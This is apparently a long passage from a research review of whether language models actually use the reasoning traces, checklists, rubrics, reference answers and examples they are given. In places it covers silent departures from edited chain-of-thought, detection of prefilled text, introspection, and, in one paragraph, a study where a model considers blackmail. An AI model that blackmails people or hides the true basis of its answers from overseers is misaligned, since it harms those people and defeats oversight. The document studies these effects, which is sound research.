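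Separating the explanations would take experiments that change one thing at a time. On RiceChem and AVeriTeC, researchers could hide the student's answer or the evidence and show the model only the edited checklist, since C depends only on the checklist. Models that had been bypassing the checklist would then start to follow it, while models that can't count would still fail. Models can fail to compute a decision even with no other input to rely on, as Pan and colleagues' judge models did without seeing the responses. The converse experiment would keep the answer or evidence visible and let the model write out its calculation.

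### What the program costs

If the program computes the decision, every mistake in the structure carries over into the decision. In the paper's example, a function capitalises 'hi' and adds an exclamation mark, but the trace misses the capitals. Under the standard prompt, a model that wrote this trace could still look at the code and answer 'HI!', whereas the program always returns 'hi!'.

| Average accuracy | Model decides | Program decides |
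|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TabFact | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Bad reasoning explains only part of this loss. The TabFact average of 0.28 is well below what guessing between two answers would give, so many queries presumably didn't run. Falcon-3 7B judges 86 per cent of the statements correctly with no query, 56 per cent when it has to write a query first, and 20 per cent when the query decides the answer. On AVeriTeC, about half of the fall comes from two of the twelve models, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3-235B, and the others lose five or six points on average.

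The loss still matters to anyone who wants an editable checklist. With the program, a teacher can be sure that her corrections count, but she loses whatever the model was doing to make good decisions despite errors in checklists that nobody corrected. Unless she checks every checklist, most will go uncorrected. The exception is RiceChem, where little is lost because the models grade just as badly without a checklist.

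### A rule the model has to guess

AVeriTeC showed the largest recovery, which Somov and colleagues explain by saying that models seem reluctant to revise a verdict they have already selected. That explanation doesn't fit their procedure. When they prompt the model again, the context contains the claim, the evidence and the edited checklist, but not the earlier verdict, so a model that repeats the verdict must have reached it again.

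A simpler reason is that the AVeriTeC prompt gives no formula for the verdict, so the model has to guess one. This isn't trivial, because an answer of True doesn't always support the claim. If the claim is that a minister never met a lobbyist and the question is whether they met, True refutes the claim. A sensible reader would check whether each answer supports or refutes the claim, and may then weigh the answers differently from C.

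C is built into the program, so the program removes this problem along with the other two. The gaps on AVeriTeC may be near zero partly because the model no longer needs the rule. Lacking the rule is a kind of computation failure, but a sentence in the prompt could fix it, and it is little evidence of what models do with a checklist they can interpret correctly.

### Is it a fault to ignore a false structure?

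A different problem with CRUXEval is that following the edited trace can conflict with the prompt. The prompt asks for the function's return value, so 8 is the correct answer, but the edited trace leads to 14. RiceChem avoids this conflict because its prompt defines the grade by the ticks. When one of seven ticks is removed, a grade of 6 follows both the instruction and the checklist. F_Strong scores both tasks the same way, so it counts some correct CRUXEval answers as failures.

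The 8 would count as a success in much of the literature on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine had already solved. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, inserted something unhelpful, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue. In most settings, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of eight attempts. The researchers call this robustness, and it is what a user wants when the goal is to solve the problem.

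One argument for following the edited structure is that the person who edits it often knows something the input doesn't contain. For example, a patient's notes record a fever, but the doctor unticks fever on the checklist because she has found out that the thermometer was broken. To the model, her edit looks exactly like the planted errors in the maths experiments. A model that follows the notes whenever they conflict with the checklist will overrule her when she has information the notes lack. It will also mislead her, because the checklist she sees no longer has much to do with the diagnosis.

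Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, take this second view but don't require a model to follow the edit. They inserted misleading steps into the reasoning of six open models, such as a restatement of a multiple-choice question with the option letters shifted by one. A model passes if it adopts the step and changes its conclusion to match, or if it openly corrects the step and keeps its conclusion. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models' average pass rates were between 46 and 58 per cent. In the other cases, the conclusion didn't fit what the model had apparently done with the step. Another language model sorted the results, so some of these cases will be misclassified. Xiong and colleagues concede that departing from a draft sometimes makes the answer more accurate, but they care more about whether someone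 who reads or edits the draft can predict the answer from it.

That seems the right place to draw the line. An open correction helps the user who wants the true answer, and it shows the doctor that her edit has not gone through, so that she can insist. A silent correction helps only the user. But Somov and colleagues' format makes an open correction impossible. On CRUXEval, the prompt allows only a trace and a final answer, and the model's reply resumes after the words "Final Answer:". A model that would have objected to y = 7 has no place to do so, and it gets the same score as a model that never used the trace.

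### Open and silent recoveries

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, gave models room to object. They changed a number in a model's correct solution to a school maths problem, let the same model finish the solution, and sorted the results by hand. They called a recovery faithful if the model reached the right answer and pointed out the error, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are all old now.

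All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. If the written number had not affected a model's output, the size of the error would have made no difference. For GPT-4, open recoveries increased and silent ones decreased, but for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase was in silent recoveries. The size of the error therefore affects what a model does even when its text shows no sign that it detected the error. This looks more like rejection without comment than like bypass, so silence alone is poor evidence that a model has skipped its reasoning.

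GPT-4 also recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text and could be copied, and least often when the wrong value appeared twice. If other models behave the same way, they should reject an edited trace more readily than a flipped tick, because the code that contradicts the trace is still in the context. The Qwen models' low follow rates on CRUXEval fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the models bypassed the trace.

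In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Noise and misleading insertions could make the remaining reasoning more than 200 per cent longer. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy fell. A model that bypassed its written reasoning would not need to write more of it to recover, so recovery probably does depend on the text.

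Models often fail to recover, though. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that models from 7 to 70 billion parameters were good at recognising irrelevant reasoning when asked to judge it. When the same reasoning was placed at the start of their own, they tended to continue it, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Larger models did worse than smaller ones after a short irrelevant opening. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with incorrect reasoning, but even then accuracy stayed well below that of solving the question from scratch. Von Recum and colleagues mostly altered one step in reasoning that the model had written itself and that had been going well, whereas Yang and colleagues supplied the opening from elsewhere, so the model had no sound work of its own to return to. An edited checklist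 is closer to von Recum's setup when one tick changes and closer to Yang's when most of them do.

Models can also bypass their written reasoning when nobody has edited it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for errors that models make and then silently correct in unedited reasoning. It found them only on problems the model had probably seen in training. A model that remembers an answer can give it without relying on the written steps. In pilot experiments that patched a model's internal activations, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) found that answers often depended only weakly on the written reasoning, especially in question answering. Short stretches of the reasoning did matter in some arithmetic and logic problems.

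### Do models notice text inserted in their name?

To reject an altered line, a model only has to treat it as wrong. It might also detect that somebody else wrote the line. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell their own output from a prefill, which is text that researchers place at the start of a model's reply.

Researchers asked a model harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text, written as if by the model, that argued for the other option. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance. They asked separately whether any of its earlier text had come from outside, which they call detection. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have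 since replaced, detected 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where the text was inserted. It never flagged its own text as inserted.

Across all models, resisting inserted text and detecting it were almost uncorrelated (0.08). When the inserted text was reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference about half the time, but in half of those cases it said, when asked, that the text was its own. When the insertion was the opening of a direct answer, the reverse was more common, and in 28 per cent of cases the model identified the text as foreign but went along with it anyway. A mismatch in style mainly affected detection, while a mismatch with the model's preference mainly affected resistance.

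A flipped tick has almost no style, so it should be hard for a model to detect as foreign. But it can conflict strongly with what the model would otherwise conclude, and that conflict drives resistance. If the pattern carries over from preferences to checklists, models will often return to their own decision without recognizing the edit. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model may mistake an edited structure for an inconsistency in the prompt. A model can do this without suspecting tampering. This mistake may also partly explain why telling models about possible edits in the prompt gave only uneven gains.

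Some evidence suggests how a model could tell that its checklist had been edited. In an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced Claude models to respond to a sentence with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. But if the researchers had added the word's internal representation to the model's activations before the word appeared, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. Adding the representation afterwards had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what it had represented before the word appeared, not only on whether the word made sense. A model could detect an edited checklist answer in a similar way, because just before each True or False it has already computed how likely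 each one is. It is unclear whether it uses that information when nobody asks.

Inserted text may also have less influence because the model wouldn't have written it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took scenarios in which a model considers blackmail and added sentences to its reasoning that might deter it. Sentences they wrote or took from other models or contexts had effects close to zero. When they had the model generate many continuations and picked one that expressed the same idea, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail altogether. They conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a piece of reasoning matters, partly because such edits trigger error correction.

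Somov and colleagues could run a version of this on RiceChem by sampling many checklists for the same student and keeping those in which the model itself left a certain item unticked. If grades follow these checklists more closely than edited ones with the same ticks, part of the gap comes from the editing itself. That would suggest the model relies on its checklist more than the edited checklists indicate, but it wouldn't help the doctor or the teacher, because they need to make edits the model wouldn't have made itself.

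## Do model judges score by the rubric they are handed?

A judge is a language model that grades a text, usually one written by another model. Its prompt contains the text, the rubric and the required format for the verdict. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges grade summaries of articles. The judge gets the article, some reference summaries, the summary to grade and a single criterion such as coherence, with a note that the scale runs from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). It must write out its reasoning before giving a number. Other judges only mark whether an answer meets a criterion.

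A rubric is supplied to the judge, unlike a checklist that the model fills in itself, so researchers can test whether the judge follows it by changing the rubric and keeping the answer fixed. If they reverse a criterion, the verdict should reverse too. If they only renumber the scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, the score should change but the judgement of the answer should stay the same. A judge that scores by general impression would fail the first test, and one that is used to giving good answers high numbers might fail the second.

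### Reversing a criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the first test on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has criteria written by clinicians. Two small models, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, wrote the answers. Another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded each answer by the original criterion and by its opposite. Its verdict flipped for 16.8 per cent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent of LLaMA's.

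| Verdicts on a criterion and its opposite | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| Neither met | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |
| Both met | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |

Nearly all the failures behind these low flip rates are cases where the judge returned "not met" for both the original criterion and its reversal, which can be correct. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor within a day, and the reversed version requires it to advise against seeing a doctor. An answer that only lists home remedies meets neither version. The verdict has to flip only if the reversal is a strict negation, such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor within a day".

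An answer can hardly meet both a criterion and its opposite, so only the 8 and 31 cases in the last row are clear errors. For Gemma's answers, the judge may have mishandled the reversal in anywhere from 1 to 83 per cent of cases. The difference between the two columns suggests that some answers did fail both versions. The same judge was used for both columns, so the difference probably came from the answers, and a weak answer is more likely to fail both versions. But the judge also returned "not met" in 91 per cent of all its verdicts on Gemma's answers, and a judge that tended to return "not met" regardless of the answer would produce much the same table.

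Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and varied the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge got both right in 37.7 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each answer, and both wrong in 17.8 per cent. Added up, the outcomes give a verdict of "met" for 59 per cent of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40 per cent of those meant to violate it.

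Either some of Mistral's answers did not do what they were supposed to, although the researchers inspected these too, or the judge could barely tell a good answer from a bad one. Such a judge would often miss a reversed criterion even if it was trying to apply it, which would be a computation failure and not a bypass. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about judges in general, especially as Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by the standards of 2026.

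Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, ran a better-controlled version of the answer edit. They took an answer that met every criterion in an expert's rubric and changed as little as possible to make it fail one or more of them. The judge had to name every failed criterion and no others. When the answer failed only one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA did this in 27 per cent of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 34 per cent.

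This standard is harsh because one mistake on any criterion makes the whole result wrong. If a judge had a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of eleven criteria, independently, it would get all eleven right only 31 per cent of the time. Larger judges do make mistakes about whether an answer meets a criterion, but they could get these scores while judging most criteria correctly.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

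Bagaria and colleagues also argue that the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text, on criteria and the judge's verdicts without showing it any answers. On new criteria, its balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88 per cent, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a classifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50 per cent. The result is less impressive in plain accuracy, which was 83 per cent for Gemma's answers. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored 89 per cent on the main HealthBench set.

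They argue that the right verdict should not be predictable from the criterion alone, but some criteria are harder to meet than others. One of their examples requires the answer to name a standard second-line drug class and a correct starting dose, and anyone could guess that a 7B model will often fail it. They also found that the judge tended to mark longer criteria as not met. A perfect judge would probably do the same, because a long criterion usually contains more conditions.

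Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the prediction, and ran the reversals to rule this out. A more direct check would be to train the same classifier on doctors' verdicts about the same answers. The result would count against the judge only if its verdicts were easier to predict than the doctors'.

### Adding requirements

Newer judges respond strongly to what a rubric contains. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade reports on the security of an artificial cloud system against a list of the system's known weaknesses. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. The rubric was a list of yes/no checks, and a report had to pass all of them.

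Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8 per cent of the correct reports when it judged them with six checks written by the researchers, but 4.2 per cent of the same reports when it used twelve checks written by another model. Many of the model-written checks called for content that the task did not require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access, and Sonnet failed reports that lacked it. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave nearly the same results, so on this task the choice of rubric affected the result far more than the choice of judge.

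Changing only the number of checks in the rubric gives even better evidence. With two of the six hand-written checks, the judge caught 52 per cent of the flawed reports. With four it caught 74 per cent, and with all six it caught every one. The share of correct reports that passed was 95.8 per cent in all three cases. This is roughly what should happen if the judge applies the criteria. Without any rubric, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, since nobody had told it to check for completeness.

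These were concrete checks, and the judge had the facts it needed to answer them. Adding a requirement is also an easier test than reversing one, because the judge never has to give credit for something it would normally mark down. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges in general pay little attention to the rubric.

The judges disagreed much more when Asgari and colleagues replaced the checks with a general scale from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that got a 5. Haiku passed 12.5 per cent of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2 per cent and Opus 79.2 per cent. When a rubric doesn't define what earns top marks, the result seems to depend a lot on how readily the model gives them.

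### Renumbering the scale

Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning can also change a judge's scores. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) paraphrased rubrics from six sources and compared the scores before and after. Even for the most stable source, the average rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the answers stayed in the same order. Some of the reordering is ordinary noise, since judges don't always give the same answer the same score twice.

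Kim and colleagues separated this noise from the effect of the change. They turned "5 = Excellent" into "1 = Excellent" and left the criteria alone. A judge that normally gives a summary 4 should give it 2 on the reversed scale, so they subtracted each reversed score from 6 before comparing it with the normal score. They also ran the normal scale twice to measure how consistently the judge scores. The excess disagreement is the share of scores that matched between the two normal runs minus the share that matched after the reversal.

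On SummEval, the set of article summaries, four of the seven judges did as follows:

| Judge | Agreement, same scale twice | Agreement, scale reversed | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

The reversal affects Gemma-4-31B much more than gpt-5.4, although the two end up almost equally consistent. Gemma gives the same score 97.7 per cent of the time when nothing changes and 80.8 per cent after the reversal, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. The rate for gpt-5.4 drops by only 4.2 points (calculated before rounding), from 86.2 to 81.9 per cent, so most of its disagreement would have occurred without the reversal.

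Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks and found excess disagreement in 34 of the 35 combinations. In 30 of them, it was above 0.02, their threshold for a difference that matters in practice. Using a larger model did not always help, as the 122B version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27B version on four of the five benchmarks.

A low figure doesn't always mean a judge applies the scale correctly. If a judge scored at random, its scores would match equally rarely in both comparisons, so its excess disagreement would be about zero. Qwen3.5-27B has the lowest figure on SummEval partly because it repeats only 81 per cent of its own scores. The reversed scale may also make a judge's scores less consistent. Two runs of gpt-4o-mini agreed 90.2 per cent of the time on the normal scale and 86.6 per cent on the reversed scale, but a run on one scale agreed with a run on the other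 only 65.0 per cent of the time. The lower consistency therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

The agreement that remains after the reversal is also evidence that the judges used the new meanings. If a judge ignored them and kept giving the same numbers, a 5 would convert to a 1 and a 4 to a 2, so only its 3s would match. On MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, no score would match, because a score and its converted version always add up to 11. The seven judges matched on 50 to 62 per cent of MT-Bench scores. Ignoring the reversal would also have turned the ranking of whole systems on SummEval upside down, but for Gemma-4-31B the rankings from the two scales correlated at 0.963.

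The judges mostly follow the rubric's definitions of the scores. Their habits in using the numbers also have some influence, but in most cases much less than the rubric. Exact agreement treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference, so a judge that is often slightly off can look worse than it is.

The effect depends on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were most affected when grading coherence or relevance, and least affected when grading consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the article. On BiGGen-Bench, the least affected ability was grounding, which also involves checking an answer against given material, and reasoning about other people's beliefs was among the most affected. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against something outside themselves, but safety, where the criteria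 are fairly explicit, doesn't fit this explanation.

### Does averaging both directions help?

Kim and colleagues propose grading everything on both scales and averaging the scores. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, this brought the judge closer to the human scores in 13 of 14 cases, though usually only slightly. For Gemma-4-31B on SummEval, the correlation rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases.

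However, these comparisons compare two passes with one, and averaging any two noisy scores tends to help. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues compare the mixed average with two passes on the normal scale and with two on the reversed scale, for four open models on five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, mixing was 2.8 percentage points better than two normal passes but only 0.2 points better than two reversed ones, so most of the benefit there came from using the reversed scale, not from combining the two.

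Averaging the scores from both directions of the scale is still useful for a leaderboard, because the result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of direction. On BiGGen-Bench, that choice decided which system came first for two of the seven judges. But averaging doesn't make the judge read the rubric any better, and the two errors cancel only if they are equal and opposite.

The order in which the prompt lists the possible scores also affects the scores judges give. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges prefer scores at certain positions in the list, much as models prefer certain options in a multiple-choice question. For most models, a few random orders were enough to reduce the resulting error, but agreement with human ratings improved mainly for the models with the strongest bias. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025)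 reported similar shifts, and recommends listing the scores from highest to lowest or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals.

### Judging several criteria at once

Many rubrics contain a dozen criteria, and judging them all at once takes less compute than judging them one by one. The judge should reach the same verdict on each criterion either way. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent tested this in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89 per cent of the criteria, but all of an answer's verdicts matched for only 36 per cent of answers.

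The second figure mostly follows from the first. If a judge changes 11 per cent of its verdicts at random, its verdicts on a set of ten criteria will all stay the same only about 30 per cent of the time. The changes aren't ordinary noise, though, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt with a different random seed.

On ResearchQA, where judges grade scientific answers from 0 to 4, scores shifted more when judges graded more criteria together. Qwen3-32B's scores moved by 0.20 points on average with two criteria and by 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed the scores.

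In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer about business ethics that cited no sources. When it judged factuality alone, it described the idea as accurate but unsupported and gave 3 out of 5. When it judged three criteria together, it described the answer as having no factual evidence and lowered the factuality score to 2. The comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

Part of the influence probably comes from the judge's own analysis of the first criterion, which is in the context when it reaches the second. The researchers measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, in ten examples. While the judge analysed the second criterion, about 17 per cent of its attention went to its analysis of the first.

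One proposed remedy trains the model to judge each criterion in a group as it would judge it alone. The model writes a joint assessment, and a slowly updated copy of the model reads each part of it alongside only the relevant criterion. Training then moves the model's predictions towards the copy's. On ResearchQA, the share of answers for which Qwen3-8B gave identical scores whether it judged the criteria together or separately rose from 22 to 59 per cent. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B didn't improve.

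Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The training assumes that separate verdicts are better than joint ones, which is doubtful for Qwen3-8B. Before training, its joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's 77 per cent of the time, and its separate verdicts 73 per cent. After training, the joint figure fell to 73 per cent. The researchers point out that seeing related criteria can sometimes help. Someone who just wants independent verdicts can get them without training by asking about each criterion separately, though this takes more calls.

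### Combining the criteria

Even if a judge gets each check right, it may combine the results in a way the rubric doesn't support. Asgari and colleagues gave Sonnet ten checks for whether an answer stays faithful to the passages it draws on. When an answer had to pass every check, 41 per cent of the answers that people considered faithful passed. When the judge read the same ten requirements as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, 75 per cent passed. They attribute the difference to the judge no longer failing an otherwise good answer over a single borderline inference. The judge chose this way of grading, though it may well be the more sensible one.

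Pan and colleagues studied the same problem with pairs of responses. In their example, one response about travel lists two options and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends one option. Each is better on two of four criteria, so the winner depends on how the criteria are weighted. If the rubric doesn't include weights, it gives no basis for choosing either response.

In the test described earlier, judges with reasoning off often named a winner despite conflicting criteria, even though the prompt explicitly banned going by the majority of criteria. The researchers swapped the order of the two responses to see whether these choices were stable. The same response won both times in 577 cases, and it was always the one that was better on more criteria. When each response was better on the same number of criteria, no choice was stable. The judges therefore behaved as if they went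 by the majority by default, and the ban did not always override this.

Switching reasoning on nearly eliminated these violations when judges saw only the verdicts, but it helped less when they had to read the actual responses. On pairs where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open model did so in 25 of 29. Some of these judges may have assessed the criteria differently from the raters and then applied the rule correctly, in which case they disagreed about the responses but still followed the rule.

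### An answer key the judge believes is wrong

The rubric can also be a reference answer, and then the judge only has to decide whether another answer matches it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones to test whether judges would still follow the reference. Each of the thirteen judges graded two answers to a question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows the reference should accept whichever answer matches the reference it is given.

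| Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions | Original reference | Random wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o probably scored 50 per cent because it mostly accepted an answer only if it was true and also matched the reference, not because it was guessing or ignoring the reference. Given a wrong reference, a judge that requires both would correctly reject the true answer, which doesn't match, but would also reject the matching answer because it is false. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell most for answers that matched the wrong reference, which fits this explanation. A judge that ignored the reference and went only by the facts would reject the matching answer and accept the true one, scoring 0 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B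 must sometimes have accepted the true answer against the reference.

The judges followed plausible wrong references more often than random ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 77 per cent when the replacement was a believable mistake. The judges followed the reference less often when it named a famous person or when the question was about a fact that never changes. This is the pattern we would expect if the judges were rejecting the reference, since a more glaring contradiction makes a model more likely to disregard the text. It is also mildly reassuring that the judges mostly followed the reference on facts that change quickly, where it is most likely to be more up to date than they are.

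In a further test, Lee and colleagues chose questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the reference, and used the judge's answer as the replacement. The gap in grading accuracy between the two references nearly disappeared. They conclude that judges can compare an answer with a reference, and fail only when the reference contradicts the model's stored knowledge. The first claim is convincing, but the second needs qualifying. The original reference contradicted the judge's own answer on these questions, yet the judge graded about as accurately with it as with the replacement. Judges are presumably less confident on questions they get wrong, so confidence may matter more than the contradiction.

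Prompting helped only partly. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's gap on all four sets of questions, but only from 49 to 34 points on SciQ with random replacements. Asking GPT-4o to reason first narrowed the gap for plausible replacements but widened it to 66 points for random ones on SciQ, apparently because reasoning gave it more opportunity to judge by the facts. Models trained to reason did much better. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points on any set, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one.

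## What happens when instructions, definitions or examples contradict what the model would otherwise conclude?

A judge given a false answer key has to follow either the key or its own knowledge. The same conflict arises outside grading when a prompt contains examples, definitions or passages that contradict what the model would otherwise conclude. Researchers create these conflicts on purpose, because when the prompt and the model's own knowledge agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

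### Wrong and flipped labels

People often show a model a few worked examples instead of describing a task. A prompt might contain eight film reviews, each followed by POS or NEG, and then a ninth for the model to label. Researchers can test whether the model learns from the labels by changing them and keeping the reviews the same.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) describes two early results that seem to disagree. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels in the examples reduced models' accuracy only slightly. In 2023, Wei and colleagues flipped every label, so that positive reviews were labeled NEG. Models the size of GPT-3 could eventually learn to label new reviews the same way, but smaller ones could not.

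*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that the two experiments measure different things. Min's random labels contain no rule to learn, and researchers score the model against the true labels, so a model can do well by ignoring the examples' labels and relying on what it knows about reviews. Wei's flipped labels follow a consistent rule, and the score is the share of answers that fit it. Min's result therefore shows that models can manage without correct labels, while Wei's shows that large models can learn from the labels when they follow a rule.

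Krishna Kumar repeated the flipping experiment with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows how often Llama-3.1 8B gave the label that the flipped rule implies, after eight correct examples and after eight flipped ones. The first column is 100% minus the model's accuracy, since these tasks have only two labels.

| Task | After correct examples | After flipped examples |
|---|---|---|
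| Film reviews (IMDB) | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 7.5% | 52.6% |
| Hate speech | 33.2% | 46.3% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 35.4% | 55.3% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 21.6% | 28.4% |

Flipped labels had a large effect on Llama, changing its answers to about 45 in every 100 film reviews. But Llama did not adopt the new rule, which it followed about as often as expected by chance, and Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't flip their labels. A rate near 50 per cent could mean that Llama chose almost at random on each review, followed some sets of examples and not others, or gave nearly every review the same label. The effect grew with the number of examples. One flipped example reduced accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight reduced it by more than 40.

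The paper's most striking figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. The two labels always differ, so no answer can match both, and even a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score zero.

The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment of the review. A model that answers POS to a glowing review is following that instruction and ignoring the examples, so the examples conflict with the instruction as well as with what the model learned. Small models may also be able to pick up flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that all the models it tested, some with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, did so to some degree on tasks that depend on understanding a text.

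Models also infer which answers are available from the labels in their examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six open models eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42 per cent with seven "cat" labels to 0 with eight. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models assigned a probability below 0.2 per cent to "dog" and 42 to 67 per cent to the nonsense words.

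Liu presents this as a failure of learning from examples, but the behaviour seems fairly reasonable. Eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always "cat", and a person who had seen only nonsense labels wouldn't answer "dog" either. The models were also base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. The result helps explain why random labels do so little harm. The model can still learn from them that the options are POS and NEG, and use its own knowledge to choose between them.

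A model can still work out the right answer when the examples contradict it. Liu read off Llama-3.2 1B's provisional answer at its middle layers and found it was right nearly every time, even after eight "cat" labels, but the later layers then replaced it.

The models Krishna Kumar and Liu tested are all small. If the effect of size found in 2023 still holds, the largest current models should follow flipped labels more often, but these experiments can't confirm it.

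### Redefined words and symbols

A definition states a rule explicitly, while examples only illustrate it. One prompt in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the right answer is 4. Every model family did better than chance at its smallest size, but more than half were at or below chance at their largest. Size therefore had the opposite effect from the one Wei and colleagues found with flipped labels. The designers hypothesized that larger models are more confident in the usual meaning. A one-line redefinition is also weaker evidence of what the user wants than a set of consistent examples.

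Those models are now several generations old, and newer work finds that a model can follow a simple redefinition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), researchers told a model that "letter" means "mouse" and had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability that the next word would be "letter" rose from 0 to 59 per cent, and the probability of "mouse" fell from 18 to 2 per cent. These figures come from a single sentence, so they don't show how often the model would follow redefinitions in general.

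The old meaning can keep some influence even when the model mostly adopts the new one. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes a study in which familiar associations still affected the relative probabilities of the right and wrong words after a word was redefined. It also describes an earlier test, WinoDict, that assigned new meanings to either familiar or made-up words. PaLM-540B, a large Google model, did worse on the familiar words. Both versions required the model to learn a definition from the prompt, so the difference suggests that the old meaning interfered.

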